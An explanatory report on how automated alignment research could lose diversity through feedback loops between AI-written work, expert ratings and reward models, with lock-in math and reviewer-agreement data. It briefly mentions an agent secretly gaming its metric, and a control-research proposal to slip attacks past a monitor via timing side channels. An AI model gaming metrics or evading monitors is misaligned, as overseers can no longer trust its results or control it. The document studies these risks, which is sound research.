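# Early-warning indicators of homogenization in automated alignment research

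## What is automated alignment research, and what would it mean for it to homogenize?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. It covers faults in current models, such as flattering a user who is wrong or obeying an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a web page. It also covers future systems that will be more capable than the people supervising them. In automated alignment research, AI agents (language models that run code and use other software over many steps) propose the studies, carry them out and write them up.

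Homogenization means a loss of variety in topics, methods or judgments without new evidence to justify it. This could happen if developers train research agents on experts' ratings while the experts form their taste partly by reading what the agents write. Both could then drift towards one approach before anyone has found out whether it is the right one.

### Agents, ratings and reward models

Agents already do some of this work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company had nine copies of its Claude Opus 4.6 model work on one problem: how to get the best out of a strong model when only a weaker model is available to teach it. Each copy had a workspace, a forum it shared with the others, and a server that scored every method it tried. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its teacher and 1 if it did as well as it could.

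In a later experiment, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five agents work on mitigating ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent read the literature, chose a method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score from benchmarks, which are fixed tests with automatic marking. Other groups have also started automating alignment research. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports on runs at the organization Arcadia Impact. In one run, a researcher who knew the task well didn't notice that an agent was spending part of its time gaming the metric.

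Anthropic's experiments relied on a number that a computer could calculate, but much of alignment research has no such number. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. In a crisp task, anyone can check success and experts agree on the answer. In a fuzzy task, it is harder to say what a good answer looks like, and reasonable experts may differ. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, while judging what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one is fuzzy. They argue that alignment has especially many fuzzy tasks because nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers have to reason from stand-ins.

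Experts usually judge work on fuzzy tasks. A rater is a person who scores or compares pieces of research, and an AI rater is a model that does the same. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton recruited ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals by Claude Opus 4.6. A score of 1 meant something a typical language model might produce, and a 5 meant something comparable to the work of a full-time safety researcher. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 1,461 arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, with a total of 2,140 ratings. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) reports that, as a check, four people rated a smaller set, at first without seeing one another's scores.

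Experts are slow and expensive, and training a language model takes a great many judgments. Reward models fill the gap. A reward model learns from a stock of ratings to predict how a rater would score something new, and developers then train other models on its predictions. Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaReward*, use a common recipe. They assembled 19,670 pairs of research ideas, each with a better and a worse member, and trained a model to give every idea a single score r so that

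P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

If two ideas have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. If idea A leads by one point, its chance is 73%, and if it leads by two, 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the recorded preferences as well as possible, but it doesn't check whether those preferences were right.

So it matters a good deal who did the rating. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had two PhD researchers and three language models rate the same 2,000 ideas, then trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores. The reward model trained on the second researcher's scores ordered about 80% of that researcher's pairs correctly. On the same pairs, the model trained on the other researcher's scores got 75% right, and the one trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's scores got 46%. This suggests that a reward model reproduces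 its rater's taste rather than measuring quality neutrally.

### What different schools count as progress

This is more than a minor worry because alignment researchers disagree about what good work looks like. An alignment school is a group of researchers who share a view of what the alignment problem is and which methods count as progress. The schools have no formal membership, and many people work in more than one, but at least four are fairly easy to tell apart.

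Researchers in the measurement school judge progress by whether a fault shrinks on a test that is hard to game. Jan Leike's essay *Alignment is not solved* suggests that where no obvious metric exists, researchers could write a rubric, optimize against it and refine it until it is hard to cheat. The fairly modest goal is a model that matches people at alignment research and that they can trust to do it.

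The theory-first school gives less weight to such tests. Its clearest statement is *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, which announces an organization of researchers from the AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, and says that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". The school looks for a theorem, or at least a principled argument, that explains why a method should keep working in conditions nobody can test.

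Conceptual researchers work mostly with arguments, and they make progress when an argument survives good criticism. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* separates empirical alignment research, which Carlsmith thinks looks like normal science, from conceptual research, which is harder to evaluate. Typical conceptual questions are what a very capable system would want, or whether a proposed safety plan rests on a hidden assumption. Cooper and colleagues built their collection for such questions, where evidence is limited and researchers must rely heavily on argument.

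The control school assumes that a model may be working against its overseers and tries to keep it harmless anyway. One typical proposal, from Baig and colleagues' data, would test whether a model inside a monitoring system can pick up useful clues from side effects, such as delays in the system's responses, and use them to get an attack past the monitor. Success means that fewer attacks get through.

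Suppose all of them rate the same paper, in which an agent has found a training method that stops a small model from asserting falsehoods under pressure. The improvement holds on a test the agent never saw. A rater from the measurement school would have good reason to score it highly. A theory-first rater might give it a 2, because the paper gives no reason to expect the same result in a far more capable model. A control researcher would want to know whether a model trying to deceive its testers could pass the same tests, and a conceptual researcher might doubt that the benchmark measures the kind of deception that matters.

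These marks are guesses based on what each school professes, but real raters do disagree about the underlying question of how far results on today's models carry over. Baig and colleagues recorded their raters discussing proposals they had scored differently, and traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would generalize. Another 21% came from different ways of weighing importance, tractability and novelty, and 17% from misreading. All ten raters did empirical work and came from two organizations, so a panel drawn from every school might well have disagreed more.

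### The loop from AI output to future raters

The concern about homogenization depends on these pieces joining into a loop:

1. AI agents produce research: proposals, experiments, papers.
2. Experts rate it.
3. A reward model learns to predict the ratings.
4. Developers train the next AI system to produce work that the reward model scores highly.
5. Experts read, cite and build on that work, and newcomers learn the field from it, so that the next round of ratings comes from people whose taste AI output has helped to form.

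Steps 1 and 2 already exist, but in Anthropic's published 2026 experiments on step 1, the agents tried to raise benchmark scores rather than win experts' approval. Chen and colleagues regard this as a safety feature, since "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". Step 2 has so far been used mainly to examine models. Baig and colleagues turned their ratings into a test of how well models predict researchers' preferences, and suggest using it to evaluate training methods.

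Step 3 has only recently reached alignment. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a model trained on the expert ratings in Cooper and colleagues' collection. The paper calls optimizing other models against this judge a natural next step, and predicts that those models will find plenty of ways to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Within alignment itself, *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) comes closest to steps 1 to 4. Ye and Benton trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment experiments, using a reward model that they kept updating with expert feedback. The expert was another model, Claude Opus 4.5, used in place of a human. They also tried training directly on the expert's scores. Scores rose at first, but longer training caused mode collapse, in which a model's outputs narrow to a few forms, so they cut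 the runs short.

Outside alignment, Gu and colleagues trained a small idea generator for each of two PhD researchers, using that researcher's reward model. They then asked the researchers to choose between their own generator's ideas and those of an older model, GPT-4.1. One researcher preferred the tailored generator in 19 of 30 comparisons and the other in 17 of 30. These counts could be due to chance, so the benefit is uncertain. The training procedure itself works, though, and nothing about it is specific to the subjects they covered.

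Nobody has to collect ratings specially, because a field that publishes its reviews and cites its papers already produces the data for step 3. Peer reviews and citation counts supplied much of the training data for Xin and colleagues, and *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) treats citations as a community's judgment and trains an idea generator on them.

Step 5 is the least certain. Gu and colleagues froze their reward models before training the generators, so the new ideas never fed back into them. Baig and colleagues had their raters revise scores after talking to one another, but did not test whether reading 135 AI-written proposals had changed anyone's standards. In alignment research as of late 2026, most parts of the loop exist separately, but the full loop is still largely a future possibility. There is least evidence that AI-written ideas change the raters' own standards.

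### Homogenization, justified agreement and lock-in

A field can lose variety for good reasons. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the luminiferous aether. As Bowkis and colleagues recall, physicists abandoned this belief because of Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Aether theories disappeared from physics, and diversity is not a good reason to bring them back. This is justified agreement, a loss of variety that happens because evidence has shown some approaches to be better.

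From a distance, homogenization looks like convergence based on evidence, but it happens without evidence against the alternatives. The nine-agent experiment is a small example. Anthropic found that agents without different starting points quickly settled on similar ideas, although no result had ruled out the others, and made much less progress.

Real cases will often be harder to classify. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that 98% of the methods its agents proposed against sycophancy used one published technique. That technique may simply be the best one, and we can't tell from the percentage alone whether it is.

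Lock-in is a further stage, in which one approach dominates and the field can no longer realistically return to the others, even if evidence favors them. For example, benchmark papers might get the highest ratings for fifteen years. Theory-first groups would lose their funding and their last students, and reward models trained on almost none of their work would score it badly. If someone then showed that the standard benchmarks miss a serious fault, everyone might accept the result, but too few people might be left who could do the alternative work or judge it. The aether theory never reached this stage, since physicists could still run the decisive experiments and change their minds.

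### Why lost variety matters

Uniformity makes even good raters less reliable as a group, because shared errors don't cancel out. Suppose nine raters each judge a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, at least five of them will be right about 90% of the time. With 25 such raters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many raters there are. Mixed cases fall in between. If nine raters make the same errors on half the questions and independent errors on the rest, the majority is right about 80% of the time.

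Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. When nine independent raters are unanimous, the chance that they are right exceeds 99.9%. Raters who always err together are unanimous every time, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than one rater's opinion. An observer who sees only the votes might not know whether the raters are independent.

Research results combine in a similar way. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers, each offering evidence that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If each paper doubled the odds that the model is safe, starting from even odds, ten independent papers would raise the odds to 1,024 to 1. But if all ten rely on the same untested assumption about how models work, together they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would put the odds nearer 2 to 1. Treating them as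 independent would then overstate the evidence for safety, even if no individual paper contained a mistake.

AI output may be more homogeneous than human output because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, agents may share weights, training data and training methods, and agents trained against one reward model inherit its biases. Training for human approval also concentrates the remaining errors where human reviewers are least likely to look. Pfau, who co-wrote that paper, argues in an online reply to Leike that science is reliable less because individuals have fine judgment than because separate groups make different mistakes and criticize one another. Relying on one model, or a few closely related ones, weakens that mechanism. Pfau also argues that researchers can't isolate the parts that depend on judgment and check those by hand, because small judgments run through all of the work, including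 which results an agent decides to plot.

The argument has limits. Human raters share teachers, fashions and blind spots, so the 90% figure makes them look better than they are, and neither Bowkis and colleagues nor Pfau estimate how much more correlated AI errors are. The argument also supports its proponents' own school of research, since Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, two of the Bowkis paper's four authors, are among the founders of Resolution. Anthropic suggests, more hopefully, that agents might make up for a lack of research taste by running very many cheap experiments.

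The harm from homogenization depends largely on whether a test independent of the raters' judgment can expose a bad idea. Where a reliable test exists, researchers can discover a mistake they share and correct it. In fuzzy work, where the raters' judgment is the only test, a mistake the raters share can go undetected. Alignment researchers also can't count on learning from failures, since the failure that reveals a mistaken safety assessment might be the release of a dangerous system. It is therefore worth looking for signs of homogenization well before that point.

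An indicator is a quantity that someone measures repeatedly because a change in it may show homogenization. There are five proposals:

- Disagreement among raters falls, so that different people's scores for the same piece of research move closer together.
- The diversity of topics and methods falls, with more and more studies crowding into a few categories.
- Citations concentrate, as a small set of papers collects a growing share of all references.
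- The variance of reward-model scores shrinks, until the model gives nearly the same score to everything new.
- Submissions from minority schools vanish from the conferences, journals and forums where the field presents its work.

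## How could AI output and human ratings lock a field into one approach?

The five indicators matter only if a field can get stuck. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually explicit account of how that could happen, though it is about chatbots and the general public rather than research. People pick up beliefs from a language model, and developers train the next model on what people write and prefer, so the next model passes on the same beliefs. Qiu and colleagues argue that this loop can leave a whole population confident of something false. They present a mathematical model, a simulation and a study of real conversations. The mathematical model is the most useful for thinking about research because it gives an exact condition for getting stuck.

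### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a group wants to estimate an unknown number μ, such as the percentage of deceptive answers that a safety test misses. In each round, every member makes one measurement, which equals μ plus random noise, and updates a running average of their own measurements. This average and its uncertainty form the member's private belief. The belief's precision (one divided by the variance) is proportional to the number of measurements, so it works as a count of evidence.

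Members also learn from each other. A member's aggregate belief is an average of their private belief and the beliefs others report, weighted by precision. If my ten measurements average 4, and you report a belief of 8 with the precision of thirty measurements, my new estimate is 7, with the precision of forty. This update follows Bayes' theorem as long as our evidence is separate. But members report only their aggregate beliefs, so I can't tell how much of your confidence comes from your own measurements and how much came from other members, perhaps including me.

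A table of numbers, the trust matrix W, records who listens to whom. Its entry for members i and j is the factor by which i multiplies the precision that j reports. A 0 means that i ignores j, and a 1 means that i takes j's confidence at face value. With a trust of 0.2, i treats a belief with the precision of fifty measurements as if it rested on ten. If p(t) lists everyone's private precision at round t and q(t) lists everyone's aggregate precision, then

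q(t+1) = p(t+1) + W·q(t)

and the estimates combine with the same weights.

In the case of interest, the N members are one AI and N−1 people who talk only to the AI. The AI trusts each person to degree λ1, which represents how strongly training makes a model follow people's preferences. Each person trusts the AI to degree λ2.

Suppose twenty people each hold one measurement's worth of evidence, and every trust level in this loop is 0.2. The AI takes a fifth of each person's evidence, which comes to 4, and each person then takes a fifth of that, or 0.8. On this first trip, most of what each person gets back is new to them, since nineteen-twentieths of it comes from other people. But nobody tracks where it came from, so on the next trip the AI treats the 0.8 as fresh evidence, and the same measurements come back as 0.64, then as 0.51. Each return is a fifth smaller than the last, so the batch's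 total weight never exceeds five times the original.

With 40 people, the AI collects 8 and each person gets back 1.6. Each later return is 1.6 times the one before, so the second is 2.56, the third is about 4.1 and the tenth is about 110, although nobody has measured anything new.

### The condition for a false belief

Each round trip multiplies old evidence by (N−1)·λ1·λ2, and this number decides the outcome. Qiu and colleagues prove that if

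(N−1)·λ1·λ2 > 1

then the group will, with probability 1, settle on a value other than the truth. If the number is below 1, everyone's belief converges on the truth. So 20 people with mutual trust of 0.2 are safe (20 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8), and 40 people are not (40 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.6). At exactly 1 the group still finds the truth but is overconfident along the way.

People can stay wrong even if they go on measuring forever, because their private evidence grows by a fixed amount each round, while above the threshold the recycled evidence grows exponentially. New measurements therefore count for less and less. Under these equations, for 40 people with trust of 0.2, the first ten rounds of measurements have about 90% of the weight in everyone's final belief, even if a million rounds follow.

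In the theorem as printed, the members' private averages fail to reach the truth, μ, which must be a slip of notation. A private average contains only a member's own measurements, so it approaches μ whatever that member thinks of the AI. The proof in the appendix defines the error using the aggregate belief, which is the quantity that fails to reach μ.

The result is also weaker than it may sound, because "false" here means only "not exactly true". In the example with 40 people, the final belief typically misses μ by about a fifteenth of the error in a single measurement, an excellent estimate for many purposes. The harm would be much greater if the early evidence shared a flaw. If everyone began with the same faulty benchmark and a better one arrived in round 30, it would hardly change their beliefs.

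How easily a real group meets the condition depends on how trust changes as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak because, with 100 people, any mutual trust above 0.1 satisfies it. They add in a footnote that people tend to trust each source less in a larger group. For example, if the AI simply averaged people's views, its trust in each person would be 1/(N−1), the number of people would cancel out, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. The paper also extends the theorem to trust that differs between people and drifts slowly, provided the sum of the products λ1·λ2 over all the people stays above 1 by some fixed margin.

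### Simulated believers and real chatbot users

In their simulation, Qiu and colleagues used opinions instead of numbers. They had the language model GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 agents, who started with views from a Reddit debating forum on one of four topics: whether public discourse has become stupider since 2016, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether the *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending was a disaster for American politics, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her own ideals by not retiring. In each round the agents consulted an "authority", also played by GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents believed it was an expert, but its only information was their opinions. A stronger model then placed each agent's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

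The agents converged on all four topics, ending near 0.1 or 0.9 rather than in the middle. In the Ginsburg run, opinions started in two camps and were almost all in one place after 200 rounds. The convergence fits the model, but the extreme positions are harder to interpret because the prompts told agents to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex. The agents were also copies of one language model and received no outside evidence. Qiu and colleagues leave the addition of new evidence, which would be the interesting case for research, to future work.

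They then looked for signs of the loop among real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. The researchers used a language model to extract several million concepts from these conversations and a clustering program to arrange them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad themes near the root. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

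Their main measure, lineage diversity, depends on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree. For each pair, they found the smallest branch that contains both. If the tree holds T concepts and that branch holds B, then

diversity = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log(T).

Diversity is close to 1 when most pairs of concepts share only the root, because B is then close to T, and it is 0 when all the concepts are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, diversity would be 0.5 if every pair shared a branch of a thousand concepts. Unlike entropy, this measure accounts for how closely related different concepts are.

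The first test was whether the diversity of users' messages fell over time. It did among GPT-4 users. Among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo, diversity fell for all concepts combined but rose for the value-laden ones, the study's main focus. The researchers suggest that users may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but say this would not explain the difference on moral and political subjects.

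The second test used the dates on which the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on exactly that date would suggest that the new version caused it. On the main measure of diversity, the trend bent downward at all three switches. The result for the first GPT-3.5-turbo switch largely held up under other measures. For the second GPT-3.5-turbo switch, three of the five alternative analyses showed no clear change, and a fourth pointed upward. In a further analysis of the most active 1% of users, which adjusted for differences between them, diversity fell after version changes on all six measures. Only two of these falls were statistically significant, and the fall on the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

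Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. One possible reason is that a new version was better at some task and drew more people to use it for that. They also measured what people ask a chatbot, while the theory is about what people believe, and someone who asks about fewer moral questions has not necessarily changed their mind about any of them.

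A laboratory study gives clearer evidence that the steps of the loop affect people's judgements. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people sets of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers labelled sets "sad" 65% of the time. New participants then gave their own answer to each set before seeing the classifier's. They answered "sad" about 50% of the time at first and 61% of the time by the last block of trials. There was no such drift when participants saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's.

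The amplification came from noise in the answers. When Glickman and Sharot trained the classifier on correct answers with a 3% tilt towards "sad", it reproduced the 3%. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it output "sad" every time, since that was the only pattern it could learn. Ratings of research are somewhere between these cases. Experts disagree a lot, and a reward model will use whatever regularity predicts their scores, so a mild preference shared by raters could become a strong one in the model. The study also found that an accurate AI improved people's judgment. Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the classifier on the second group's answers, so the experiment covered only one cycle of the feedback loop.

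### What carries over to research

In the loop of ratings and AI-written research, the raters correspond to the people in the model, and the reward model and the agents trained on it correspond to the AI. λ1 is how closely training follows each rater, and λ2 is how far reading AI-written work shifts a rater's own standards. Earlier AI output helped to form the raters' taste, so developers who treat each new batch of ratings as an independent judgment of quality count evidence twice. With a panel of ten raters, mutual trust of 0.32 would be enough to cross the threshold. But nobody has measured λ2 for alignment researchers, so we don't know which side of the threshold the field is on, or would be on if the loop closed.

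Experiments don't automatically break the loop in the model, where people make a fresh measurement every round and still get stuck. But the model leaves out some important things that researchers do. Its members never grow suspicious of the AI, whereas a real person with a thousand measurements averaging 4 would eventually question the AI's confident answer of 7 and start to trust it less. Its measurements are also all equally good, while a researcher can design one experiment that is worth hundreds of ordinary ones. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion, as forces that work against lock-in, but they leave open how strong these are.

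Another way to avoid lock-in is to track where evidence came from. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small language models on invented reports, some of which introduced a new observation while others only repeated an old one. With ordinary training, eight repetitions of the same observation shifted a model's belief by about one unit of log-odds, enough to raise it from 50% to 73%. Extra training on provenance cut this drift by 89–91%, and the models still responded to new observations. However, the prompts stated where every report came from. Citations partly provide this information for published findings, but there is no equivalent for taste. A rater who gives a proposal a 4 probably can't say how many AI-written proposals shaped that opinion.

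Two simulations of science suggest that outside evidence gives only partial protection against lock-in. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) simulates agents that run experiments, build theories and copy parts of each other's theories. The simulation uses no AI. Like real scientists, the agents can judge a theory only by the data their community has collected, but the simulation also records how well each theory fits the hidden truth. Over 2,301 runs, a stronger preference for copying successful-looking theories was associated with less variety, better theories in the bottom quarter (a correlation of 0.36) and worse ones in the top quarter (−0.57). Average theory quality hardly changed. Part of the problem is that agents tend to collect data where their theories already work, so evidence against a popular theory is slow to appear.

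The other simulation, in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026), includes an AI adviser. A research strategy consists of twenty yes-or-no decisions. For ten of them, an agent can ask the AI, which recommends whatever the most successful agent is doing. Agents test the advice and adopt it only if their own results improve. Variety during the search was 25% lower on average than in communities without AI. When the AI's ten decisions had little to do with the other ten, and agents asked for advice only moderately often, communities ended up with better strategies. But when the two sets of decisions were closely linked, or agents relied on the AI heavily, communities tended to settle too early on a mediocre strategy. Nearly all communities eventually agreed on a single strategy with or without AI, but the AI changed how soon they agreed and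 which strategy they chose.

In alignment, outside evidence probably protects least in fuzzy work, where raters have little to consult except one another and the literature.

A field can still change its mind as long as somebody holds the alternative view. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) models the eighteenth-century dispute about combustion, with sixteen agents weighing the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston against the theory that it takes up oxygen. For 80 rounds the agents saw burnt material lose weight, and they favored phlogiston. Then the material began to gain weight, and after a delay and a period of uncertainty, the agents switched to oxygen. But each agent considers both theories throughout, and the weight it gives to a theory can become tiny without ever reaching zero. In a real field,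 unfashionable theories depend on particular people, who retire or leave.

### A shrinking school: an illustration

This example uses invented numbers to show how a school of thought could disappear. The school starts with 20% of the places on the panels that rate research, so its odds (its places divided by everyone else's) are 0.25. In each round, the next raters come from the people whose work scored well. The school's work scores somewhat lower than the others', so each round multiplies its odds by 0.8.

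| Rounds | Odds | Share of places |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.082 | 7.6% |
| 10 | 0.027 | 2.6% |
| 15 | 0.009 | 0.9% |

After ten rounds the school has lost most of its influence, but the loss is still reversible. Suppose a new result then casts doubt on the dominant approach, and each round now multiplies the school's odds by 1.25. Ten rounds later it is back at 20%. If the result is strong enough to double the odds each round, the school passes 20% within four rounds.

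By this arithmetic the school's share never reaches zero, but the school can still end up with no members. If there are 100 places, 2.6% means two or three people, and by round 15 the expected number is below one. The school could disappear sooner by chance. If the field filled each of the 100 places independently, with a 2.6% chance of choosing someone from the school, there would be a 7% chance of choosing nobody from it in that round. If the chance for each place were 7.6%, the chance of choosing nobody from the school would be less than one in 2,000. In a larger field with 1,000 places, the expected number would not fall below one until about round 25.

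Once nobody is left to rate, teach or hire for the school, its odds are zero, and multiplying them by 1.25 or any other number leaves them at zero. Mathematicians call this an absorbing state, meaning one that a process can enter but can't leave. A school that has lost all its raters may still recover if its members teach, because their students may become raters later, or if they run a laboratory, because they can hire.

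Even after a school has lost all its members, its papers remain, and outsiders could try to rebuild the school from them. An AI trained on those papers might help, but no members would be left to notice if it had misunderstood the papers. Revival would therefore be very difficult, though not strictly impossible, and that is enough for lock-in.

### When decline begins to feed itself

In the illustration, the multiplier stays at 0.8 whatever the school's size. In practice, a small school may do worse because it is small. It may have too few supervisors to attract students, or too little work in the training data for a reward model to score its good papers highly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a school's odds normally grow by 10% a round if it holds more than 10% of the places, and shrink by 20% if it holds less.

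Suppose a school holds 20%, and a passing fashion multiplies its odds by 0.8 in each round that the fashion lasts. If the fashion lasts three rounds, the school drops to 11.3% and then recovers by itself, but if it lasts four, the school drops to 9.3% and keeps shrinking after the fashion has passed. At that point the school still has nine of the 100 raters, and perhaps professors and students too, so it is far from the absorbing state, but it will reach that state unless it gets help.

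*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) presents a model of a related problem that has this sort of threshold. In the model, people who use AI lose skill, which leads them to use AI more. For some settings, the population has two stable states, and its starting point determines which one it reaches. If people keep practicing enough while they work with AI, only one stable state remains. The model also treats variety of output and preservation of skill as separate goals, which may need different measures. This suggests that a research field could keep producing varied papers, with AI agents writing in the style of every school of thought, while fewer and fewer people were able to judge them.

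An indicator's lead time therefore has to be measured to when a school crosses the threshold, if there is one, and not to when its last member leaves. A school below the threshold can still recover if someone funds posts for it or reserves places for it on panels. Once it reaches the absorbing state, these measures can't help because it has no members left.

Delay is dangerous because a school of thought becomes harder to rescue as it shrinks. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes a "sociotechnical lock-in", in which people stay in an arrangement that serves them less and less well because leaving is hard. In the invented example, lifting the school back above 10% would take one or two extra raters in the round when it slips to 9.3%. By the time it holds 2.6%, it would take about eight, and the school would have mostly stopped training the people who could fill that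 role.

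## Does falling disagreement among raters show that they are converging?

Falling disagreement among raters can be a sign that their tastes are converging, because experts with similar tastes should give the same piece of research similar scores. It is the most obvious of the five indicators, and some conferences already publish the scores needed to calculate it. But scores can also move closer because the papers, the rating scale or the panel members have changed. Most of the evidence on this comes from peer review at machine learning conferences rather than from alignment research.

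### Disagreement about a paper and differences between papers

Suppose several raters score each of many papers. The within-item variance, W, measures how much the scores for a single paper vary, averaged over all the papers. The between-item variance, B, measures how much the papers' underlying average scores vary. To estimate B, analysts take the variance of the papers' observed averages and subtract the part that comes from disagreement among raters. If every paper had four reviews and W were 2, they would subtract 2/4 = 0.5.

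The intraclass correlation is the share of all variation that comes from differences between papers:

intraclass correlation = B / (B + W)

It is also the expected correlation between two raters' scores for the same paper. A value of 1 means that raters always give a paper the same score, and a value of 0 means that one rater's score doesn't help predict another's.

Krippendorff's alpha, another common statistic, compares two kinds of disagreement:

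alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For numerical scores, observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two scores of the same paper, which equals 2W. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between two scores drawn at random from the whole collection, which is about 2(W + B). In a large collection, alpha is therefore almost equal to the intraclass correlation. Its advantages are mostly practical, since it can be calculated when some scores are missing and also works for ranks and categories.

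Both statistics are ratios, so they can fall even when raw disagreement falls. Suppose two raters score three papers 2 and 4, 5 and 7, and 8 and 10. The raters are always two points apart, but they put the papers in the same order. W is 2, B is 8 and the intraclass correlation is 0.8. The next year they score three new papers 5 and 6, 6 and 5, and 5 and 6. They are now always one point apart, and W has dropped to 0.5. But whenever one rater scores a paper above another, the other rater scores it below, and the estimated intraclass correlation is −1, the lowest value possible with two raters. Someone who tracked only W would report that the raters were converging.

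### Falling disagreement at ICLR

Something similar but much milder happened at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine learning conferences. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) analyzed the scores that reviewers gave before discussion. From 2023 to 2025, the conference used the same review form and the same six-step scale from 1 to 10.

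| Year | Papers | Variance within papers | Variance between papers | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 2.27 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 2.18 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 2.05 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

Raw disagreement fell by about a tenth, but reviewers agreed less about which papers were better, because the differences between papers shrank much faster. If the variance between papers had stayed at 0.73, the same fall in disagreement would have raised the intraclass correlation to 0.26.

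Most of the change was at the top of the scale. The share of 8s, which meant a clear accept, fell from 12.0% to 7.8%, while the share of low scores stayed near a third. By 2025, six in ten scores were a 5 or a 6, on either side of the acceptance threshold. Among reviewers who called themselves confident, too, scores for the same paper moved slightly closer together, but the correlation between them dropped from about 0.27 to 0.20.

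Arbuzov and colleagues can't tell whether the papers became more alike or the reviewers became reluctant to give an 8. The difference matters for detecting homogenization. AI-written papers that resemble one another would lower B, while raters whose tastes had merged would lower W. If both fell by half, the intraclass correlation wouldn't change, even though the papers and the raters had both become more uniform.

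One remedy is a probe set, a fixed collection of research outputs that raters score again at every measurement. Since the outputs stay the same, any change in B or W must come from the raters or from how they record their scores.

Disagreement among raters can fall because of a change in how scores are recorded. For its 2027 conference, whose reviews appeared in autumn 2026, ICLR moved to a four-point scale, and papers had about three reviews each instead of four. The share of papers on which all reviewers gave the same score rose from 6.0% in 2025 to 23.7%, but the correlation between two reviews of the same paper fell from 0.19 to 0.16. The model that Arbuzov and colleagues fitted to the scores assumes that reviewers make independent errors, and it predicts 22.5% unanimity, so the coarser scale and smaller panels explain nearly all of the increase. ICLR had used a four-point scale once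 before, in 2020. Nearly a quarter of papers had unanimous scores that year too, yet Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.39, the lowest of the four years from 2017 to 2020.

The trend in disagreement also depends on which papers are counted. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used ICLR's final scores from 2017 to 2025 to estimate how often two separate committees would reach different decisions on the same paper. With two reviewers on each committee, estimated disagreement rose by 0.62 percentage points a year among papers that reached a decision. When Huang included withdrawn papers, the rise shrank to 0.21 points a year, which could easily be chance. Authors with poor scores tend to withdraw, and by 2025 a quarter of all papers were withdrawn. Withdrawals remove many of the papers that reviewers agree are weak, and the remaining ones are harder to tell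 apart.

### Agreement after discussion

At ICLR, reviewers first score a paper separately. The authors then reply, the reviewers can discuss the paper, and some of them change their scores. The decline in disagreement that Arbuzov and colleagues found is visible only in first-round scores. Huang's scores date from after discussion and show no clear trend.

This process makes reviewers agree much more. Among the 2025 papers that authors did not withdraw, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33. Reviewers raised 30% of the scores and lowered 1.5%. They raised about half of the scores that were more than 2.5 points below a paper's other reviews, but lowered only one in twenty of those at least 2.5 points above.

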